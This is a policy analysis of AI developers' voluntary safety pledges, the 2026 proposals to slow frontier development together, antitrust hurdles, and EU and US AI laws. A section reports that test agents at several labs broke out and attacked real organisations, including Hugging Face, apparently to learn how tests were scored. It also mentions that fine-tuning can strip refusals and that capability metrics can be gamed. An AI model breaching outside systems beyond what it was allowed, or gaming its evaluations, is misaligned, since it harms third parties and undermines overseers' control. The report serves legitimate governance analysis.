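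Each company also judges for itself whether its rivals' safeguards are comparable or its own lead is significant, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. However, a promise to pause while rivals continued may never have been believable. If Anthropic had paused in 2026 and lost its customers to a less careful company, the pause might have protected nobody. Its old pledge was most useful as an example for other companies, but few followed it.

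Some restraint continued even though no rule required it. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, only to a small group of trusted organisations. It also gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its models, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. xAI, by contrast, was prepared to supply the military "without ideological constraints". The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. A supplier that refuses a contract loses money, but its refusal may do little to change what the buyer can get.

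### When the careful companies' agents broke out

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accessed external computer systems without authorisation during tests. All four companies had signed both sets of commitments and published safety frameworks. The incidents cast doubt on the assumption behind the competitive erosion argument that careful firms start out safe and the danger comes from elsewhere.

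From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and published a technical report in August. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

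On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. Both companies paused some of their work after these discoveries.

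None of these incidents was a catastrophe of the kind that safety frameworks describe, and the companies were testing models for hacking ability, as they had promised to do in the first White House commitment. But the commitments concentrated on checks before a model's public release, and here the danger arose during the checks. The Seoul text did mention assessing risks during training "as appropriate". In the evidence the Future of Life Institute collected before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was the only company to describe how outside testing related to its internal use of models. It had finished that testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the reviewers had flagged the period before then as largely unassessed.

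The danger a developer poses depends on both how capable its models are and how careful it is. Suppose a firm with a modest model has a 5% yearly chance that an agent escapes, and the agent could do $1 million of damage. The firm's expected damage is $50,000 a year. A leading firm might have only a 1% chance, but if its agents could do $100 million of damage, its expected damage would be $1 million a year, or 20 times as much. In 2026 the companies with the most detailed safety policies also had the most capable models. Similarly, most of the contamination that remained under the leafy greens agreement probably came from its members.

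The incidents are not a reliable ranking of the companies, because those that run demanding tests and publish the results will report more failures than those that do neither. The reviewers found almost nothing to assess in the testing done at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. Alibaba had an incident in which an agent acted without permission, and the reviewers thought the company handled it properly. A similar breakout at a company with little monitoring might come to light only if the victim noticed. Even OpenAI did not identify the agents as its own until four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

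The evidence supports two worries. The first is that a few careless companies can do harm even when most are careful. xAI's image tool did harm that its rivals' refusals largely prevented on their own services. The second is that the careful companies' own standards may be too low. The breakouts happened at firms that most accounts would count among the careful majority, and raising every other developer to those firms' mid-2026 standard would not have prevented the breakouts.

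### What the pledges were good for

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers the developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. He includes them because, by his account, they were the arrangement in force for the most capable systems.

The voluntary commitments let outsiders see when a company backed away from them. Anthropic could not quietly abandon its promise to pause, because the promise was in writing. METR's *Published company policies* includes nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4, which anyone can compare. This kind of check is not possible for a developer that never made a promise, such as DeepSeek.

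The voluntary commitments also gave companies a model to copy. By the end of 2025, eleven other developers had followed Anthropic with their own safety frameworks, which increasingly cover the same subjects. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the 2026 index after publishing a fuller framework.

A reader with experience of voluntary schemes in other industries argued in a comment on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that breaking a pledge can hurt a company even when no regulator enforces it. A company that abandons a promise looks untrustworthy to its staff and the public. If it used the promise to advertise its products, it may face a claim for deceptive advertising, and a listed company may face one for misleading its shareholders. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle existing teams and procedures. These pressures did not stop four leading developers from weakening their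 pause pledges. They also apply only to companies that promised something definite, which gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague.

The pledges may matter more in court than the companies intended. Industry practice is evidence of what reasonable care requires in a negligence case, and plaintiffs suing xAI over Grok already cite it. If most developers test for a danger and block it, a developer that does neither will find it harder to argue that the precautions were impractical, even if it never signed a pledge.

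However, following industry custom does not prove that a company took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A court could also find that every AI developer had been too lax. But it is more likely to base the standard of care on the leading firms' practices, and in that case any leader that weakened its practices would lower the standard for everyone else.

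Courts would also have difficulty with the wording of the commitments. Wang and colleagues found "protecting children" and "advancing privacy" too broad to score consistently, and a judge would need more exact terms to decide whether a company had fallen short. Lawsuits also come only after the harm, when the developer may be unable to pay for it.

Vague text is less of an obstacle for legislators, who can make it precise. When the White House announced the first commitments, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine predicted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that they might shape later rules and support formal regulation. Roughly as predicted, American and European lawmakers later built on the frameworks. The law has in turn affected the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI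 published fuller ones as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached.

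## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development together

By mid-2026, several leading AI developers had safety policies that let them do less on safety if their rivals did less. By the same reasoning, they should also be willing to do more if their rivals do more. Starting in June, Anthropic and then OpenAI said so publicly and proposed ways for the whole industry to slow down at the same time.

### What the companies proposed

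Anthropic published an essay in June on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that designs and builds its own successor. The company said it would probably slow down or temporarily stop development if its closest rivals did the same and others could verify it. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic saw little use in pausing alone, since that would mostly change which company was in front.

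*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July, gave the idea of slowing down together its name, and Amodei adopted the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face had also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

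Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers most needed to study. Current models do show it, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would first admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with an employee's access who check that a company keeps its promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states such as China. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

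On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested defining such limits as levels of capability that developers would agree not to pass until they could better understand and monitor their models. He would measure capability partly by perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If a text has N tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in position i, the log-perplexity is −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and the perplexity is e raised to that power. A model with a perplexity of 2 is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

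OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). These must be log-perplexities, because perplexity cannot be less than 1. If they are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2 or less. Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2, though he did not know what they would be. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

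OpenAI and Anthropic both published longer statements on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises the two principles they proposed. The limits could rise over time, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The criteria for passing the first should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

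In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. He also wanted regulators to be able to block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. His most specific proposal was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to help build the next one.

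The waiting period would matter more as development got faster. If each generation of models needs the previous one's help, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow 26. At today's pace neither wait is likely to limit anyone much, but if AI could build its successor in a week, even the 14-day wait would cut the number of generations by two-thirds. A company could weaken the rule by deciding that a new model did not advance the frontier, or by using an older model that was nearly as good.

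### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and said the pause had "real competitive cost". It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept comparable standards.

Anthropic's main sacrifice was a delay in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, at least six weeks later, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to safety and alignment, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. (Alignment is the work of making models behave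 as people intend.)

Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest rival, the delay would use up about half of it. But six weeks is a small part of the year or two that he hoped to gain for safety research. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would advance about 77% further in a year than it would have in a full year at the old speed. Some progress would also continue during the delay, since its researchers could keep looking for better training methods.

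The delay did not cover models that were already finished. Anthropic released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, reports that the company has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

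Rivals followed where doing so required little of them. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman agreed in September to admit embedded evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right" without promising anything. OpenAI responded to the six-week delay the same day with principles for shared limits. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

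Amodei thinks other companies might eventually follow because of what he calls the race to the top. Thousands of people have applied to Anthropic, many of them because of one of its responsible practices. He asks those who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Competition then strengthens safety practices instead of eroding them, since careless firms lose staff.

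Hiring pressure probably spreads some safety practices between companies. But it is strongest where companies want the same few researchers and can copy the practice without giving up much, and a long delay in training would mean giving up a lot. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and so draws its rivals into racing on both. He considers even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate". If he is right, raising every company to that standard would do little to make up for the faster development.

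The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic's share price. The company had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a new stock is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a different kind of agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that the signatories agreed developers should have. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor checks it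 again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement.

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates, as CNA (2026) reports.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly |
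| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The Accord's deadlines improve on the 2023 White House commitments because an outsider can see in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The Accord created no new legal requirements, so a signatory faces no legal penalty for missing a date. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord also contains no commitment to slow down, so a company could meet all four deadlines while training its next model as fast as it liked.

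Each company will choose its own auditor, as Peanut Corporation of America did. The American Conservative's opinion article *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Accenture would risk losing $200 million a year by displeasing Anthropic. A board committee might reduce the problem if it chose the auditor and received the auditor's reports directly.

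Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the six. Neither are Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which make open-weight models and did badly in the Future of Life Institute's July index. xAI also did badly there but did sign.

### When a pact would hold

The proposals share a difficulty, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose each lab gets 5 points if every lab joins a pact to slow down. A lab that joins while a rival stays out gets −10, because it loses customers and the danger remains. For simplicity, a lab that stays out gets 0 if at least one other lab also stays out.

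| What the lab does | Every rival joins | At least one rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Joins | 5 | −10 |
| Stays out | 3 or 8 | 0 |

The outcome depends on a lone defector's payoff. If that payoff is 3, no lab wants to leave a pact that everybody has joined, because its payoff would fall from 5 to 3, so full membership needs no penalties. But having no pact is equally stable, because the first lab to join would go from 0 to −10. If q is the chance that all the rivals join, joining is worth 5q − 10(1 − q) and staying out is worth 3q, so joining is better only when q is above 83%. With four rivals that decide independently, the lab would have to be about 96% sure of each one.

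If a lone defector gets 8 points instead of 5, each lab gains 3 by leaving the pact, so the pact fails unless defectors expect to lose more than 3. If investigators would catch only half of the defectors, the penalty has to exceed 6 points.

A pledge that takes effect only when every lab has signed solves part of this. If one lab refuses, everyone keeps racing, so the refusing lab gets 0 instead of 8 and no signatory ends up with −10. Signing is therefore the better choice even when the temptation to defect is large. Anthropic's offer in June was close to such a pledge. But a single lab can block the pact, and a lab that prefers racing will do so. If the others go ahead without that lab, it gets 8 as the lone defector.

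Signing also does not stop a lab from cheating later, but repetition helps deter it. Suppose the pact runs for ten periods, and the others abandon it as soon as they catch a cheat, after which everyone gets 0. An honest lab gets 50 points in total. A cheat gets 8 in every period until the others find out, so cheating beats honesty only if it stays hidden for seven periods or more. With good monitoring, the pact could survive without fines. The argument fails if a cheat can win a permanent lead in a period or two, and a successful step towards recursive self-improvement might give it such a lead.

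Researchers led by the computer scientist The Anh Han have studied richer versions of the same problem. In their models, teams race towards a valuable technology, and each team either takes safety precautions, which slow it down, or skips them and risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy whoever is doing well. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) found that punishing unsafe teams can slow them down but can also hold back innovation where the danger is small. In several scenarios, rewarding safe teams avoided this. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) let teams choose whether to make a binding pledge, and punished those that broke it. This led to good outcomes in every version of a short race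 that they considered, whether peers or an institution did the punishing.

The 2022 result is the best theoretical support for a pact like Amodei's, because it needs no rule for companies that never pledge. But it assumes that others can observe a broken promise and will punish it, and that the harm from a disaster falls on the team that caused it. The harm from an AI disaster could fall mostly on other people, so developers would have less reason to pledge than the teams in the model do.

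Real developers also have different payoffs. A slowdown tends to preserve the companies' ranking, so the leader gains most from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. He agreed that commercial pressure leads to a race to the bottom, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. A company in fourth place might get much less than 5 points from a pact, and it would take a larger penalty to keep that company from leaving.

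### Finding a measure that everyone accepts

A pact needs a limit that means the same thing at every company. David Manheim, writing as Davidmanheim (2026), pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that perplexity per token doesn't meet this requirement. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 words and each has a total log-loss, the sum of −ln pᵢ, of 1,040. If the first splits the text into 1,300 tokens, it scores 0.80 per token. If the second splits it into 1,600, it scores 0.65 and appears to have passed the range that Pachocki singled out, although it predicts no better.

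Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the arithmetic, because dividing by words instead of tokens gives both models 1.04. Manheim answered that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs changing to be fair. His complaint is more about trust than measurement, and a pact with no penalties would rely on trust.

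Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, raised problems that are harder to fix. A developer could train its model to do slightly worse at predicting text without losing the abilities that matter. A limit on pretraining would also leave developers free to improve a model after pretraining. Even a company that stayed below every limit would keep discovering better methods, and anyone who stole them could end the slowdown suddenly. He preferred to cap the computing power developers may use, or to require a delay before they deploy a model.

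Manheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most measures, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would be inadequate. He wanted all training to stop until the companies agreed on rules. That is safer if the danger is near, but companies would have to accept the greatest loss before knowing what they would get in return.

A cap on computing power would be simpler to state and might be easier to check, since large data centres are hard to hide. Its weakness is the opposite of a perplexity limit's, because developers who find more efficient methods can build a more capable model with the same computing power. Combining the two would be sensible, and Pachocki wanted perplexity used alongside other measurements.

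Whichever measure they choose, someone must check it inside the companies, because a company could report a false score. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, so outsiders can now partly see how fast it is moving. Checking a pact would require the same access at every member, and the evaluators would have to tell the other members whether a company was keeping to the limits without revealing its research. INPO does something similar for nuclear utilities, but those utilities were not competing to develop better reactors.

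### Antitrust law

Antitrust law might forbid the pact even if the companies trusted one another. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that a company cannot defend them by showing that they did some good. Felstead, whose research covers antitrust and AI, argues that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

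The legal risk depends on the design. He compares versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, even under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. Developers could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

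Monitoring, a duty to notify rivals and a penalty for leaving make a pact hold in the payoff example, but they also get it into legal trouble because they are evidence that an agreement exists.

Companies might not be able to defend the pact by arguing that it makes people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding in effect that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. But companies would still risk years of litigation and triple damages. A friendly administration could not remove that risk, because state attorneys general can also sue.

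Some critics think antitrust suspicion of a joint slowdown is justified. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, and that established companies could afford expensive rules that would strangle new ones. A joint delay could be profitable even if AI were harmless. If five labs each planned to spend $10 billion on a new model mainly to keep up with the others, agreeing to wait a year would postpone $50 billion of spending and leave their market shares about the same, while customers would wait a year longer for a better product.

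This is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow, and Felstead agrees that AI companies should not get a general one. He wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which are already reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also suggested new legislation modelled on existing laws that protect joint research and information sharing. A law requiring every developer to stop at a given threshold would be simpler, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

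Companies cannot use antitrust law to justify delaying much of what they say they want. Each can give evaluators access, publish its perplexity scores or postpone its own training without an agreement with the others, as Anthropic and OpenAI have shown.

### Developers who would not join

If American companies agreed on a pact among themselves, they would still face competition from China. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers worked at half speed for a year while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by six months, which would erase a six-month lead and halve a twelve-month one. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, because they would slow down too.

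Amodei treats this as a limit on how far democracies can slow down alone, and wants to keep American controls on exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety. These aims partly conflict. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article by Alberto, quotes China's state-run Global Times calling his plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and keep American "monopolistic hegemony". A Chinese company has little reason to join a pact that keeps it in second place unless it gets something in return or fears the same disaster. A shared fear is possible, since runaway agents would endanger Chinese systems too. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, though that is much easier to agree on than a limit on progress.

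Open-weight models pose a different problem, wherever their developers are based. Anyone who downloads such a model can measure its perplexity, so these developers would be the easiest to check against a limit. But that check would happen after release, when nobody can recall the copies. A pact would have to require tests before release, which gives these developers another reason not to join.

A company outside the pact matters less if it is far behind. A pact among the few companies at the frontier would delay the most capable and possibly most dangerous models, even if weaker ones kept improving. It would need to loosen or end once an outsider caught up, so the members' lead limits how long they can slow down. They could use that time to develop defences against the models that outsiders will later build.

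### A president who does not want to slow down

Amodei preferred regulation to a private pact. He wrote in September that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to pace development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In the payoff example, a law could impose the penalty of more than 3 points on a lab that had never joined a pact, which the pact's members cannot do. A law would also remove most of the antitrust problem.

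According to Alberto, Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His reasoning resembles that of the lone defector who gets 8 points, except that the players are countries. It is strongest if a lead in AI lasts and a disaster is unlikely. If winning carelessly could mean losing control of the technology, coming first would be worth much less.

The companies have responded to the president partly by working with him. The Accord commits its six signatories to regular meetings on safety standards and leaves open the possibility that Congress could later turn its measures into law. The meetings could settle how to measure capability and what evaluators may report, both of which a pact would need. But the companies could not safely use them to agree on a date for a joint pause without clearer antitrust rules.

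Others doubt that Congress should settle for pacing. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, replied to Amodei's second essay that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, complained by contrast that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it, according to Freedom Bunker.

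The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's midterms and take control in January 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that a clash with Trump over AI restrictions is possible. Pachocki has warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, so the companies may have to decide whether to slow down before any federal law requires it.

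## AI safety laws and the developers they do not reach

The EU and California already require frontier developers to do some of what the companies had promised voluntarily, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. These laws apply whether or not a company made or kept such promises. But each covers only models or companies above a certain size, and regulators have barely begun to enforce them.

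### What the laws require

Lawmakers cannot easily define a dangerous model, so they set thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶, ten times higher.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
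|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers with models above 10²⁶ and revenue above $500 million | The same as California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect weights, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | Similar to California's |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
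| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU also places lighter duties on smaller general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training content (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass.

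SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework, but California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer then breaks it. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, although a vague promise is still hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. California does not appear to have announced any penalties under the law.

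The EU and California laws differ far more in their fines than in their duties. Suppose testing would delay a release by a month and cost a developer $500 million, and a developer that skipped it had a 50% chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter a company that cared only about money. The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in revenue up to $1.5 billion. California would have to prove a thousand separate violations to reach $1 billion, so its law depends mostly on the embarrassment and lawsuits that disclosure can bring.

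### Who signed the European code

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

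Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds Meta whether or not it signs. If Meta sells a model in Europe that is above the threshold, it has to show in some other way that it has assessed and reduced the risks. The same applies to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had also stayed out of the Seoul commitments.

The law also applies to Mistral, which promised a safety framework in Seoul but had not published one two years later. The code requires signatories with systemic-risk models to give their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Signatories do not always have to publish their frameworks in full, so the office may know things about Mistral that the public does not.

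### The first European cases

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks later it sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It asked the largest developers how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release.

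On 6 November the office sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken out of their tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It did not know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe, and had learned of some from the press. A reporting duty cannot help with incidents that a company has not noticed, and Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

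Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, received on 24 November.

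The companies may have a defence because the AI Act exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market, and the breakouts happened during tests. But Article 55 requires the makers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that arise from developing them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. If the exemption applies, the most detailed AI law in force will not cover the most serious failures of 2026, even though they happened at companies that had signed its code.

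### Small developers, foreign developers and open weights

A count of training operations does not capture abilities that a developer adds afterwards. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that a model can become more capable by spending longer on each answer, by producing many answers and choosing the best, or by using tools and a memory. In his example, an ability needs 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can compute for longer. The second figure is a hundredth of the American thresholds and a tenth of the European one. Developers can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of an existing one.

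A strong model can fall below the European threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took around 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but only if it notices the model. Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful for deciding which models to look at but inadequate as a whole system of regulation.

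The revenue threshold in the state laws spares small firms the cost of compliance, as American food law does for businesses with less than about $1 million in sales. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue could train a frontier model without meeting the most extensive requirements. In California, it would still have to describe the model publicly and report incidents.

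A law can reach foreign developers if they want to do business where it applies. The AI Act covers any model that a company places on the European market, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. A developer with no European office or customers to lose has little reason to comply.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in these laws, and the size of that gap depends on how far they trail the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. In November 2026, Amodei estimated a longer lag of 6 to 12 months, but he was comparing American models with Chinese ones. The two comparisons overlap because the strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Both estimates depend on which abilities are measured.

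Whatever its exact length, the lag between closed and open-weight models limits what a law on closed models can achieve. Suppose regulators make every closed developer block help with a dangerous laboratory technique, and open-weight models catch up nine months later. The law delays access to that help by nine months, unless it also keeps open-weight developers from releasing models with that ability. The EU excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but not from its duties on systemic risk. But anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it until its refusals disappear. Ansari suggests that cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do, but this doesn't help when a model runs on its user's own computer.

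### Comparing AI law with food law

| Tool | American food law | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Plants must register, and FDA can suspend them | Developers must notify the Commission of models above the threshold | New York requires registration |
| Preventive duties | Written plan to control hazards | Risk assessment, testing and safeguards | Developers follow their own frameworks |
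| Inspection | Unannounced visits to plants | Requests for documents and tests of models | No routine inspection |
| Tracing | Officials match bacteria from patients and factories | Developers report serious incidents | Developers report critical incidents |
| Recall | FDA can order one | The Commission can order a model's withdrawal or recall | No recall power |
| Personal liability | Managers can go to prison | Fines on companies | Fines on companies |

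On paper, the European law has most of the tools that American food law has, but not the rule under which John Park, a supermarket president, was convicted over a dirty warehouse he had the authority to clean up. A fine of 3% of revenue falls on shareholders, so an AI executive who decides to skip a test faces less personal risk than the manager of a food plant.

Regulators also learn of harm differently under the two kinds of law. Doctors and state laboratories report Salmonella cases whether or not the food company wants them to, and a genetic match can identify the factory. AI incident reporting starts with the developer, and an outside victim may see an attack without knowing whose model carried it out, as Hugging Face did in July. An independent reporting system for victims, similar to the one CDC runs for food poisoning, would help, though no one has an equivalent of genome sequencing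 to reliably match an attack to a model.

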